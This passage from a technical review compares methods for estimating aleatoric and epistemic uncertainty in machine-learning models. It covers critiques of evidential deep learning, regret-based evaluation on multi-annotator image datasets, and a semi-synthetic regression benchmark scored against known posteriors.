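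Hofman and colleagues also trained for 20 epochs instead of 50, generally took settings from the original papers instead of searching for them, and fixed the score in advance instead of reporting the best aggregator. Their results tables don't list accuracy or correctness AUROC for this task, so it is unclear how much of the deficit comes from poor ranking.

Hofman and colleagues see the weak OOD results as support for earlier criticism of evidential learning. In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that a network cannot reliably learn a second-order distribution by minimising a loss on ordinary labels. For example, the second-order distributions for the coin and the Swahili word have the same mean, so a loss computed from the mean is the same for both.

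EDL instead averages the loss over the second-order distribution. With the Brier score, this average is 0.5 for the coin's distribution and 1 for the word's, whichever label occurs. Training therefore favours the distribution without epistemic uncertainty, however few labels there are. EDL's penalty on evidence for wrong classes has the opposite effect, so the strength of the penalty helps determine how much epistemic uncertainty the network outputs. The probly benchmark used a final penalty strength of 1 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on ImageNet. Bengs and colleagues warn that such parameters make the amount of epistemic uncertainty largely arbitrary.

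*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) avoids part of the difficulty by using data with several labels per input.

*Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues, 2024) adds that evidential measures of epistemic uncertainty are relative, not absolute. This is a problem for someone who needs to know how much a model has left to learn, but it doesn't affect AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (Shen and Wornell, 2024) concludes that these methods are better understood as OOD detectors, and that any success on practical tasks comes despite poor uncertainty estimates. Neither criticism implies that EDL and PostNet should be bad at OOD detection, so PostNet's AUROC of 0.564 on ImageNet may be due more to its training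 than to the theoretical flaw.

### What shared code can equalise

A common package makes comparisons fairer by letting every method use the same network, data and metric. Other researchers can also rerun or extend the comparison, as Paplhám and colleagues did when they built their regret evaluation on probly. The clearest example of the benefit is the credal wrapper's reuse of one ensemble.

Giving each method equally suitable settings is harder. On the letter data, EDL and DUQ averaged 0.177 and 0.202 in active learning, while a single network trained on randomly selected examples reached 0.934, so EDL and DUQ had evidently learned very little. DUQ was among the better methods on CIFAR-10, at 0.824, so its settings probably did not suit the letter data. For one credal method, the original paper listed no settings for the priors and its code repository was empty, so Hofman and colleagues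 chose ten priors themselves. The small variation between their three runs shows that the results are repeatable, but not that each method had suitable settings.

*Torch-Uncertainty* (Lafage, Laurent and colleagues, 2025) addresses part of this problem. The library offers 26 metrics and can save the best version of a network for each one during training, because different metrics often reach their best values at different epochs. Users can also combine methods, for example in an ensemble of dropout networks. In the paper's ImageNet test, an ensemble of three separately pretrained vision transformers raised the far-OOD AUROC from 0.908 to 0.921.

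Lehmann, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Lightning UQ Box*, extend the comparison to numerical predictions, such as a storm's wind speed from a satellite image. They measured how much the typical error fell when the model abstained on its most uncertain images. For one Bayesian method, the error fell by 0.17 on one storm dataset and 1.56 on the other. For DUE, a method based on Gaussian processes, abstaining slightly increased the error on both. Shared code makes such differences visible, but determining whether they come from the method or its settings would require tuning every method equally on each dataset and task.

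## Scoring epistemic uncertainty by regret on images with many labels

Most benchmarks grade epistemic uncertainty scores by how well they work for OOD detection or active learning. Paplhám and colleagues graded them by regret instead. They approximated the true label distribution of each image from the labels that many people had given it, then checked whether the methods that do well on regret also do well on the usual tasks.

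### Risk, Bayes risk and regret

For one input, let p be the true label distribution and q the model's prediction. The risk is the expected loss of the model's prediction when the label follows p. The Bayes risk is the expected loss of the best possible prediction, and regret is the difference between the two. For the log loss, this gives

$$\underbrace{\text{CE}(p,q)}_{\text{risk}} = \underbrace{H(p)}_{\text{Bayes risk}} + \underbrace{\text{KL}(p\parallel q)}_{\text{regret}}$$

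In this framework, the Bayes risk is the true aleatoric uncertainty and regret is the true epistemic uncertainty. Suppose an image has a true probability of 0.9 for "cat" and 0.1 for "dog", and the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.55:

| Loss | Risk | Bayes risk | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.618 | 0.325 | 0.293 |
| Brier | 0.425 | 0.180 | 0.245 |
| Zero-one | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |

The zero-one regret is 0 because the model still chooses the more probable class. The same prediction can therefore have high regret under one loss and none under another.

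A deployed model cannot compute its regret because p is unknown. But a Bayesian model can average its regret over the distributions that are plausible under its posterior. The loss-based decomposition of Hofman and colleagues does this by treating each ensemble member's prediction in turn as the true distribution. For the log loss, this average is the mutual information.

For the squared loss, regret is the squared difference between the model's prediction and the true mean. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the ensemble's two members predict 120 and 130 mmHg, so the ensemble predicts their average, 125. Its regret is 25 whichever member is right, which equals the variance of the members' predictions.

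Mutual information and predictive variance are therefore only estimates of regret. Both are 0 when all ensemble members make the same mistake, and a test against actual regret penalizes this underestimate.

### What each task rewards

*Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (Franc and Paplhám, 2025) introduced a predictor that abstains when its expected regret exceeds a fixed penalty for abstaining. This suits a system that can refer inputs to a better-informed expert. Referring a fair coin toss to the expert would gain nothing, because the expert could not predict it either.

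The regret task evaluates this kind of abstention. At each coverage level, the model answers the inputs with the lowest uncertainty scores, and the metric averages the regret on the answered inputs over all levels. Selective prediction averages the risk instead. The best possible uncertainty score is therefore the regret itself in the regret task and the risk in selective prediction.

Risk and regret can rank two images in opposite orders. Suppose one image is ambiguous, with true probabilities of (0.5, 0.5), and the model predicts exactly that. Its risk is 0.693 nats and its regret is 0. A second, clear image certainly shows a cat, but the model gives "cat" a probability of only 0.55, so its risk and regret are both 0.598 nats. Selective prediction rejects the ambiguous image first, whereas the regret task rejects the clear one first.

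Paplhám and colleagues rescale the area under the regret–coverage curve as they do the risk–coverage area, so that the best ordering scores 0 and a random one scores 1. With these two images, ordering by regret gives an average regret of 0 at half coverage and 0.299 at full coverage, for an area of 0.149. Ordering by risk gives 0.598 and 0.299, for an area of 0.448. A random ordering has an area of 0.299 on average, so the rescaled area for the risk ordering is 2, which is worse than chance.

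In OOD detection, the best score is the density ratio described earlier (unfamiliar over familiar), because a detector should catch as many unfamiliar inputs as possible for each familiar input it wrongly flags. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two bell curves of equal width, one centred on 0 for the familiar data and one on 2 for the unfamiliar data. The density ratio flags the value 2 before −3, because 2 is about seven times more likely under the unfamiliar data than under the familiar data, while −3 is about 3,000 times less likely. A detector based on familiarity alone flags −3 first, because −3 is much rarer than 2 in the familiar data.

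In active learning, the best single input to label is the one expected to reduce the retrained model's risk the most. Retraining does not change the Bayes risk, so the expected fall in risk equals the expected fall in average regret over the test distribution. Suppose labelling an unusual image would remove a regret of 0.6, but only one in 10,000 test images resembles it. The average regret would fall by 0.00006. If labelling a common kind of image would remove a regret of 0.05 on 5% of test images, the average would fall by 0.0025, about 40 times as much.

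Mutual information is the best score for choosing a single image to label when the goal is to learn about a Bayesian model's weights, but benchmarks usually measure accuracy and add labels in batches. The images with the highest mutual information may be near-duplicates, so labelling all of them would add little more information than labelling one.

Paplhám and colleagues worked out all these ideal scores for a one-dimensional curve that oscillates quickly on the left, is very noisy on the right, and has few training points in between. They fitted a Bayesian regression to 50 points and used each ideal score to select 20% of the inputs. The inputs selected by risk lay in the noisy region. Only about 41% of them were also selected by regret, and almost none were selected for OOD detection or active learning. They built the curve to have these separate regions, so the example shows that the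 ideal scores can differ but not how often they do.

### Unfamiliar inputs and uncertain labels

Li and colleagues go further and argue that a classifier trained only on familiar classes is unsuited to OOD detection. They trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks and used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely above chance, because training had not required the network to learn what distinguishes cats from dogs.

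Uncertain labels cause a different failure. Classifiers are more uncertain about ImageNet photographs with several valid labels, even though these photographs are familiar. When Li and colleagues used scores based on the classifier's outputs to separate only these photographs from unfamiliar ones, the AUROC was about 0.6.

They also object to using epistemic uncertainty for OOD detection. With unlimited training data, a Bayesian model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears, even though unfamiliar images still exist. In their experiment with a Laplace approximation on three classes, OOD detection worsened as the training set grew. But this model had only one trainable layer. Members of a more flexible ensemble could still disagree about unfamiliar images if the training data do not determine their predictions on those images.

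These results explain why OOD detection can fail, but it can still be useful. Zhang and colleagues found AUROCs of about 0.9 on some datasets even with the simplest detector. Li and colleagues train a linear classifier on the network's representations of familiar and unfamiliar images to estimate the error that no detector could avoid. A nonlinear classifier might separate the two kinds of images better, so the unavoidable error could be smaller than they report.

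### Starting from the decision

If the tasks have different ideal scores, someone has to choose among them. Bickford Smith, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, argue that the terms "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have come to cover too many different quantities. They start from a decision and its loss, and define uncertainty as the lowest expected loss that any action can achieve under the model's predictions. This is the variance when predicting a number with the squared loss, and the entropy when predicting probabilities with the log loss.

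In their framework, the reducible part of this uncertainty is how much it is expected to fall with more data. This depends on which data one can collect and how the model learns from them. If a hospital can order only more scans of the same kind, for example, uncertainty that a blood test would resolve is not reducible.

Bickford Smith and colleagues also show that mutual information can be a poor estimate of this reduction. The earlier two-class learner, which initially considers all class probabilities equally likely, has an entropy of 0.693 nats and a mutual information of 0.193. Unlimited data would reduce its entropy by the full 0.693 if the outcome is always the same, but not at all if the outcome is a fair coin toss. The value 0.193 is correct only as an average over the class probabilities that the learner initially considered possible.

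They therefore keep a model's own uncertainty separate from its measured performance, which requires an outside reference. The excess loss relative to that reference has the same form as regret. Alamri and colleagues instead include the reference in their decomposition, through the bias term.

### Combining the two true components

A user may want to limit both risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues consider a system that should answer as many inputs as possible while the average risk and the average regret of its answers stay within set budgets. Let A be the Bayes risk of an input and E its regret. They prove that the best system answers an input if

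$$(1-\lambda)A+\lambda E\le\tau, \qquad \tfrac12\le\lambda\le 1$$

where the budgets determine the weight λ and the threshold τ.

The proof assigns a weight to each budget, a for risk and b for regret. Since the risk is the Bayes risk A plus the regret E, answering an input incurs a penalty of a(A + E) + bE, or aA + (a + b)E. The system should answer whenever this penalty is low enough. Dividing the weights on A and E by their sum gives E the weight λ = (a + b)/(2a + b). This is 1/2 when only the risk matters (b = 0), which orders inputs by total risk, and 1 when only regret matters (a = 0). Regret never gets less weight than the Bayes risk because it is also part of the total risk.

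The ambiguous image above has A = 0.693 and E = 0, and the clear one has A = 0 and E = 0.598. The system rejects the ambiguous image first if λ is below 0.54 and the clear one first if λ is above 0.54. A method that estimates A and E separately and accurately could serve both kinds of user by changing only λ.

The Pareto gap measures how far a method is from this ideal. For every λ and threshold, the true A and E give the best attainable combination of coverage, risk and regret. Paplhám and colleagues measure the distance from this combination to the closest one that a weighted sum of the method's two estimates can reach, counting only the quantities on which the method is worse. They average these distances and rescale the result so that 0 means optimal and 1 means random. They choose the best weights using the test data, so the metric measures what a method could achieve with ideal tuning.

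Unlike the correlation test of Mucsányi and colleagues, the Pareto gap does not penalize two estimates for being similar. But a large gap does not necessarily mean the estimates are poorly separated, since well-separated but noisy estimates would also have one.

### Fourteen methods on ten datasets

Paplhám and colleagues tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H and nine other datasets. Eight of the nine come from DCIC, a suite published in *Is one annotation enough?* (Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues, 2022). They include MiceBone and QualityMRI, which the probly benchmark also uses, and images of plankton and trees. The ninth, APPA-REAL, contains photographs of faces, each with several people's guesses of the subject's age.

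For CIFAR-10, the researchers trained small ResNets from scratch on one label per image. For DCIC, they fine-tuned pretrained networks, and for APPA-REAL they trained a small network on features from a frozen age-estimation model. On these datasets they could train on either the full annotator distributions or a single label per image. The unfamiliar inputs for APPA-REAL included faces of dolls, animals and drawn characters.

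They ranked the methods by their epistemic scores on each task. The table shows how strongly the regret ranking correlates with the others, using the log loss for classification and the absolute error for age. Where two values appear, they are for near and far OOD datasets.

| Dataset | Regret, another training run | OOD detection | Active learning | Selective prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10H | 0.93 | 0.18, 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.96 |
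| DCIC, median | 0.71 | 0.21 | −0.06 | 0.81 |
| APPA-REAL | 0.92 | 0.64, 0.47 | −0.08 | 0.92 |

The DCIC medians leave out three datasets on which the regret ranking changed too much between training runs. On CIFAR-10H, the regret ranking was stable but almost uncorrelated with the rankings for OOD detection and active learning. With only fourteen methods, a correlation of 0.18 is compatible with true values from roughly −0.4 to 0.65, which rules out close agreement between the tasks but not a moderate relationship.

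The disagreement also depends on the metric. On CIFAR-10H, the ranking by zero-one regret correlated at 0.53 with near OOD detection. The ranking by the original regret area, without rescaling, correlated with near OOD detection at 0.91 on APPA-REAL but still only at 0.14 on CIFAR-10H.

Rescaling is meant to remove the quality of the predictions from the comparison, but it can reward poor predictors. The table shows six methods' ranks on CIFAR-10H:

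| Method | Near OOD | Active learning | Selective, log | Regret, log | Regret, Brier | Original regret area, log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDL | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 0.814 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.112 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 | 0.122 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.156 |
| Deep ensemble | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 | 0.136 |
| PostNet | 6 | 12 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 0.319 |

EDL ranks first on the rescaled log-loss regret but has the largest original area of all fourteen methods. Its average regret of about 0.8 nats suggests that it often gives even the correct class a probability of only about 0.45. This underconfidence makes images easy to rank by regret. If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.4 on one clear image and 0.6 on another, the regrets are 0.92 and 0.51, and any uncertainty score that falls as confidence rises puts them in the right order. EDL's first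 place is therefore weak evidence that its uncertainty score reflects what the network has not learned.

The same pattern appears on APPA-REAL. PostNet ranked first on rescaled regret, but its age estimates were off by 8.3 years on average, compared with about 5.9 for most methods. A user choosing a complete system should also look at the original area.

The contrast between tasks was clearest for DDU on DCIC. DDU had the highest average AUROC for OOD detection, 0.921, but ranked fourteenth of fifteen methods on regret (the researchers added one method for DCIC). Its rescaled regret area was 0.949, hardly better than random.

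The regret task agreed closely with selective prediction on CIFAR-10H because true risk and regret ordered the images almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.99. The regret task can add information only where risk and regret differ. On Treeversity#6, a DCIC dataset of tree images, training on the annotator distributions lowered the correlation between risk and regret from 0.95 to 0.52. The correlation between the two tasks' rankings of methods then fell to 0.25.

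### Choosing labels by the true regret

Paplhám and colleagues also used the annotator distributions to run active learning with the true regret rather than an estimate of it. On most DCIC datasets, they started with 500 labelled images and added 500 more in each of eight rounds.

When each new image came with its full annotator distribution, selecting images by true regret gave an average accuracy within 3% of random selection. When each new image came with a single label, selecting by true regret did worse than random selection in every run on six of seven datasets. On Pig, for example, the average accuracy was 0.477 with true regret and 0.510 with random selection. Standard scores from the same network, such as its entropy, did better than true regret in 79 of 81 comparisons.

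True regret worked better on APPA-REAL, where it beat random selection for all fourteen methods when the networks learned from annotator distributions. For ten of the methods, however, one of the method's own scores beat true regret.

The difference between local and global regret can explain these results, since images with high regret may have little in common with the rest of the test set. Selecting 500 images at once may add to the problem if many of them are similar. On DCIC, the loss also did not match the task, because the researchers selected images by log-loss regret but measured accuracy.

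Accuracy in active learning was only weakly related to how well an epistemic score ranked regret. Across 31 ways of choosing images for the same network on CIFAR-10, average accuracy correlated at only 0.17 with how well the score ranked the retrained models' log-loss regret, but at 0.76 with how low that regret was.

### The correlation between the true components

Paplhám and colleagues also used the annotator distributions to check the main objection to the 2024 correlation test, which is that the true quantities may themselves be correlated. On CIFAR-10H, the Bayes risk and the regret had a rank correlation of 0.87. On DCIC, the correlation was at most 0.62 for networks trained on annotator distributions.

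This is far above 0.39, the most that Mucsányi and colleagues had considered unavoidable on CIFAR-10. They calculated it from only the spread of the ensemble's predictions, whereas regret also includes bias. If regret is the right definition of epistemic uncertainty, many of the correlations reported in 2024 are less damaging than they seemed.

The correlation of 0.87 depends on the loss and the training labels as well as the images. For the zero-one loss, the correlation on CIFAR-10H was only 0.22. On every DCIC dataset, networks trained on a single label per image had a higher log-loss correlation than networks trained on annotator distributions. A likely reason is that single labels encourage overconfidence, which causes the most regret on ambiguous images.

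Errors in the votes can also raise the correlation, because Bayes risk and regret depend on the same votes. Suppose a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 on an obvious cat. If all fifty annotators agree, the measured Bayes risk is 0 and the regret is 0.001. If one of them clicks "dog" by mistake, the Bayes risk rises to 0.098 and the regret to 0.041, although neither the image nor the model has changed.

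EDL's two estimates had a correlation of 0.999, which is higher than even a true correlation of 0.87 would explain. EDL still had the smallest Pareto gap on CIFAR-10H, 0.064, while SNGP's estimates had a correlation of 0.64 and its gap was 0.255. A method can do well on the combined task on this dataset even if its two estimates are nearly identical, because a single good score is almost enough.

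Of the datasets with stable regret rankings, only Pig and Treeversity#6 clearly separated risk from regret. If current methods measured the two components separately, combining their estimates should have helped on these two datasets. For the median method, the best combination reduced the Pareto gap by only 4% on Pig and 9% on Treeversity#6 compared with the best single estimate, leaving gaps of 0.40 and 0.28. BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, had the largest reduction on Treeversity#6, at 22%.

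These small gains are better evidence against current methods than the high correlations, because the true components differ on these images. But the evidence comes from only two datasets, and part of the remaining gap may be due to inaccurate estimates of both quantities.

### Votes and model errors

Regret measured against annotators' votes is only as reliable as the votes. Schmarje and colleagues distinguish annotators' mistakes from their differing interpretations of an image, but the regret calculation treats both as true ambiguity. This is reasonable for APPA-REAL, where the task is to predict what people would guess. It is less reasonable for plankton, where an organism belongs to one species even if annotators cannot identify it. Suppose annotators split 60–40 between two species and a network correctly gives the majority's choice a probability of 0.99. Its measured regret is 1.18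 nats, and it would be lower if the network's probabilities were closer to the annotators' split.

A second limitation is that regret has several causes. A model may have seen too little data, its design may be unsuitable, or training may have stopped at a poor solution. Paplhám and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not separate these causes. On CIFAR-10, increasing the number of labels from 2,000 to 10,000 reduced average regret from 2.19 to 0.59 nats. A network trained with a different recipe on 45,000 images still had a regret of 0.34 nats. If overconfidence causes part of that, rescaling the probabilities might reduce it without new labels.

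This mixture affects how one should grade second-order methods. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman argue in *Position* that these methods miss bias, so they overstate aleatoric and understate epistemic uncertainty. *Can we trust our models?* (2026) replies that missing bias does not make these methods untrustworthy everywhere. It proves that a calibrated spread of a second-order distribution cannot also represent bias. A method calibrated in this sense could therefore still do poorly on the regret task wherever bias causes most of the regret.

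## Scoring against a known posterior on semi-synthetic tables

*A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk* (Wizgall, Tirpitz, Seiler, Ritter and Mucsányi, August 2026) avoids the errors in annotators' votes by using generated labels. It compares each estimate directly with a computed true value, whereas Mucsányi's 2024 benchmark had to rely on indirect tests.

### Real inputs and invented targets

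The tasks are regression problems, in which a model predicts a number from the columns of a table. Wizgall and colleagues took 13 public tables on subjects such as wine, concrete and diamonds, with 4 to 21 input columns and about 900 to 54,000 rows. They kept the inputs and threw away the original targets, such as the wines' quality ratings.

To make new targets, they drew one function from a chosen prior (a probability distribution over functions), computed its value at each training input, and added Gaussian noise with a variance fixed beforehand. They then applied Bayes' rule to the same prior and the noisy training data to get the posterior, which describes how probable each function is given the data. The prior is correct by construction here, whereas on real data a wrong prior can make the posterior wrong.

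The calculation is short for a single input. Suppose the function's value there has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and three measurements with a noise variance of 1 give 2, 3 and 3. Then

$$\text{posterior variance}=\frac{1}{1+3}=0.25,\qquad \text{posterior mean}=\frac{2+3+3}{1+3}=2$$

The prior pulls the mean below the measurements' average of 2.67. In the benchmark, the prior also links the function's values at different inputs, so a measurement at one input reduces uncertainty about the function at similar inputs.

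The researchers used three priors. The first is a Gaussian process, whose functions vary in smoothness from table to table. The second is a sum of 200 small decision trees, which gives functions with sudden jumps. The third is a neural network with random weights and one hidden layer of 50 units, which gives smooth functions. The Gaussian process posterior has an exact formula. The researchers sampled the other two posteriors with Markov chain Monte Carlo. Because this method can converge slowly, they checked how often the true function lay inside the central 90% of the sampled values. It did at about 90% of the test points for each prior.

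The noise followed one of four patterns: constant, rising steadily in one direction, high in two separate regions, or jumping at a boundary. The training data came either from the whole table or only from the four fifths of rows closest to its average, in which case a model had to extrapolate to the rest. Thirteen tables, three priors, four noise patterns and two kinds of training coverage make 312 tasks, and the researchers generated each with ten random seeds.

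### Noise, spread and gap

Posterior risk is the expected loss of a predictor averaged over all true functions still plausible given the training data, with each function weighted by its posterior probability. Let a be the prediction at one input, σ² the noise variance there, and m and v the posterior mean and variance of the function's value. Under the squared loss,

$$\text{posterior risk}=\underbrace{\sigma^2}_{\text{noise}}+\underbrace{v}_{\text{spread}}+\underbrace{(a-m)^2}_{\text{gap}}$$

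The noise is the true aleatoric uncertainty. The spread and the gap together are the true epistemic uncertainty, which the paper calls posterior excess risk. In the example above, the posterior mean is 2 and the variance is 0.25. If a model predicts 3, its epistemic uncertainty is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25. Adding the noise, which is also 1, gives a posterior risk of 2.25.

Averaging the regret directly over the plausible functions gives the same answer. Suppose the function's value is either 1.5 or 2.5, each with probability one half, so the mean is again 2 and the variance is 0.25. The prediction of 3 then has a regret of either 2.25 or 0.25, and the average is 1.25.

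The formula resembles the split into noise, spread and bias that Mucsányi and his co-authors used in 2024, but here the spread measures how much the possible true functions differ, given the data, rather than how much the ensemble's members disagree. This spread is therefore the same for every method.

Two simpler definitions of epistemic uncertainty each leave something out. Posterior variance omits the gap. Regret compares the prediction with the one function that happens to be true, so it omits the uncertainty about which function that is. The table shows a case where each goes wrong:

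| Case | Posterior mean and variance | Prediction | True value | Posterior variance | Regret | Posterior excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plenty of data, model too simple | 2 and 0.01 | 5 | 2.1 | 0.01 | 8.41 | 9.01 |
| No data, lucky guess | 0 and 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 1.64 |

In the first case, the data determine the function almost completely, but the model is too simple to fit it, so the posterior variance is tiny although the prediction is far off. In the second case, the regret is 0, but nobody could have known from the data that the guess was right. A system that used regret to measure ignorance would count this input as fully understood.

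Regret is still what a user eventually incurs. Posterior excess risk is the average regret over the plausible functions, so it is the best forecast of regret that the data allow. Actual regret also depends on chance, so even a perfect epistemic estimate would correlate imperfectly with it.

### Which methods came closest

Wizgall and colleagues tested 17 methods, spanning Bayesian linear regression, Gaussian processes, ensembles of decision trees and neural networks. They tuned every method separately on each of the 312 tasks, using 30 rounds of automated search. The search chose settings that gave good predictions and good total uncertainty, so it did not favour any particular split of that uncertainty into two parts. This treated the methods more evenly than the probly benchmark did, which took most settings from the original papers.

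The metric is the rank correlation between a method's estimates and the true values over the test inputs. It ranged from 0.16 to 0.69 for epistemic uncertainty and from 0.42 to 0.86 for aleatoric uncertainty. VLGP and SNGP-Het agreed best with the true values for both kinds of uncertainty. VLGP fits one Gaussian process to the function and another to the logarithm of the noise variance. SNGP-Het adds an output for the noise to SNGP, from the 2024 benchmark.

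The two worst were DEUP and the regression version of EDL. DEUP trains a second network to predict the first network's squared error and subtracts an estimate of the noise. Wizgall and colleagues had no repeated measurements to estimate the noise at each input, so they subtracted one average value everywhere. Suppose two inputs have noise variances of 0.1 and 0.5 and regrets of 0.04 and 0.02. Their expected squared errors are 0.14 and 0.52, and subtracting the same constant from both leaves the second input looking more uncertain, although its regret is lower. DEUP might do better where the noise is constant or repeated measurements exist.

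In regression, as in classification, the fit to the data does not determine how much of EDL's uncertainty is epistemic. The network outputs a parameter ν that divides the total variance into an aleatoric share of ν/(1 + ν) and an epistemic share of 1/(1 + ν). These shares are 0.5 and 0.5 if ν is 1, and 0.9 and 0.1 if ν is 9. Jürgens and colleagues showed in 2024 that the other parameters can adjust so that both values of ν give exactly the same predicted distribution of labels. EDL's penalty term pushes ν down harder where the errors are larger, so noisy regions tend to get high epistemic estimates too.

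For every method, the epistemic estimates followed posterior variance more closely than posterior excess risk, and they followed regret only weakly. The methods therefore partly capture the uncertainty that the data leave, but largely miss their own prediction errors. Accuracy probably also affects the ranking, because when a model predicts close to the posterior mean, its posterior excess risk is almost equal to the posterior variance, which is easier to estimate.

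The ranking hardly depended on the noise pattern or the coverage. It varied more between priors, because methods did better when the true function came from a prior like their own. The tree ensembles had an average rank of 9.0 when trees generated the function and 12.8 otherwise. Still, VLGP, SNGP-Het and an ordinary Gaussian process were the top three for epistemic uncertainty under all three priors, and DEUP and EDL were the bottom two. The Gaussian processes' success on functions with jumps is better evidence for them than their success on functions from the random neural networks, which are smooth and so suit a Gaussian process well.

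### Spectral normalization

SNGP-Het had a correlation of 0.65 with posterior excess risk, compared with 0.38 for deep kernel learning, which also places a Gaussian process on top of a neural network. One difference is that SNGP-Het uses spectral normalization, which limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. Without a constraint, a network may give an unfamiliar input almost the same representation as a training example, and no output layer could then flag the input as unfamiliar.

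To test whether spectral normalization explains the difference, Wizgall and colleagues added it to eight other neural-network methods and retuned them. As a control, they tuned the same methods with strong weight decay, which keeps weights small. They also measured how well nearby inputs keep their relative distances inside the network. Spectral normalization raised this measure by 0.21 on average, and weight decay raised it by 0.01.

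The effect on the epistemic estimates depended on where a method gets them:

| Method | Source of the epistemic estimate | Change with spectral normalization | Change with weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace | One network's representation | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| FSP-Laplace | One network's representation | +0.11 | +0.05 |
| DEUP | One network's representation | +0.11 | +0.02 |
| EDL | One network's representation | +0.11 | +0.02 |
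| Deep ensemble | Disagreement between networks | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Dropout | Disagreement between passes | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Bagging | Disagreement between networks | −0.03 | −0.04 |
| SWAG | Disagreement between sampled networks | −0.08 | −0.02 |

The changes are in the rank correlation with posterior excess risk. FSP-Laplace is a Laplace approximation with a prior over functions instead of weights. Bagging trains each network on a different part of the data.

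The paper attributes the gains of the two Laplace methods, whose estimates improved most on tasks where distance preservation improved most, to preserved distances. DEUP and EDL showed no such relationship. Spectral normalization also cut the prediction errors of all four improved methods by more than half, so better predictions probably contributed. Under either explanation, spectral normalization is worth trying with a Laplace approximation, while an ensemble seems to gain nothing from it.

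### Excess entanglement

With known true values, the researchers could also settle, for these tasks, how strongly the two kinds of uncertainty are really correlated. They define excess entanglement as the correlation between a method's two estimates minus the correlation between the true quantities:

$$\Delta=\rho(u_e,u_a)-\rho(U_e,U_a)$$

A value of 0 means the estimates are exactly as correlated as the true values. Posterior variance and noise had an average correlation of 0.42. Some correlation is expected. In the linear model of Fellaji and colleagues, for example, more noise also means more epistemic uncertainty.

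The size of the excess depends on which definition of epistemic uncertainty supplies the true correlation:

| Method | Correlation of the estimates | Excess, posterior excess risk | Excess, posterior variance | Excess, regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.36 | +0.10 | −0.07 | +0.22 |
| Laplace | 0.40 | +0.20 | −0.02 | +0.28 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.46 | +0.17 | +0.04 | +0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.50 | +0.24 | +0.08 | +0.37 |
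| VLGP | 0.51 | +0.21 | +0.09 | +0.38 |
| SWAG | 0.57 | +0.34 | +0.15 | +0.44 |
| EDL | 0.57 | +0.35 | +0.15 | +0.44 |
| NGBoost-NIG | 1.00 | +0.71 | +0.58 | +0.85 |

NGBoost-NIG is an evidential method built from decision trees. Its two estimates ranked the inputs identically, so they amount to a single score.

Most methods try to estimate posterior variance, and against that target the excess is small for all but a few. Wizgall and colleagues conclude that entanglement is less severe than the 2024 benchmark suggested. Their result is milder mainly because the raw correlations are lower, not because the true correlation is subtracted. The raw correlations here are mostly between 0.33 and 0.57, while in 2024 they were at least 0.78 on ImageNet. A regression network has separate outputs for its prediction and for the noise, whereas a classifier derives both estimates from the same probabilities,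 so the new result does not show that the 2024 correlations were harmless.

A low excess also does not prove that a method's estimates are accurate. The deep ensemble had a lower excess than VLGP under all three definitions, but VLGP's estimates were closer to the truth.

VLGP's own excess may arise because its formula raises the aleatoric estimate when the noise level is uncertain. If the logarithm of the noise variance has a posterior variance of 1, the estimate is about 1.65 times as high as it would be without that uncertainty. Where data are sparse, both the noise level and the function are uncertain, so the aleatoric and epistemic estimates would rise together. The paper proposes a test of this hypothesis but does not report running it.

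### White wine and red wine

The wine test shows how using OOD detection as a proxy affects an actual ranking of methods, whereas the theoretical objections concern an ideal score. Wizgall and colleagues took models trained on white wines with the invented targets and used their epistemic estimates to tell red wines from held-out white wines. Both tables record the same eleven chemical measurements.

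The ranking of methods by AUROC on OOD detection initially had a rank correlation of 0.78 with their ranking in the main benchmark (the paper reports this as a Kendall's W of 0.89), which made OOD detection look like an excellent proxy. However, most red wines lie far from the white ones, and the Mahalanobis distance alone reached an AUROC of 0.982. The researchers therefore selected red and white wines that were equally far from the training data, which left about 134 of each.

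| Score | AUROC, all wines | AUROC, equal distance |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.979 | 0.566 |
| VLGP | 0.979 | 0.534 |
| SNGP-Het | 0.976 | 0.547 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.968 | 0.666 |
| Bagging | 0.960 | 0.639 |
| DEUP | 0.590 | 0.521 |
| EDL | 0.482 | 0.569 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.982 | 0.537 |
| Classifier trained on wine colour | 0.997 | 0.954 |

When distance was equalized, the rank correlation with the main benchmark fell to 0.28, or to about zero with posterior variance as the target. A benchmark based on OOD detection could therefore rank either VLGP or the deep ensemble higher, depending on which unfamiliar wines it included.

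The classifier's AUROC of 0.954 shows that the selected wines still differ in their combinations of measurements, chiefly in having less sulfur dioxide for their acidity. But true epistemic uncertainty would not detect them nearly as well. On the tasks with a Gaussian-process prior, the exact posterior variance was 1.36 times as high on the red wines as on the white ones, and its AUROC was only 0.643. An epistemic score with a much higher AUROC on this test would therefore be measuring something other than epistemic uncertainty.

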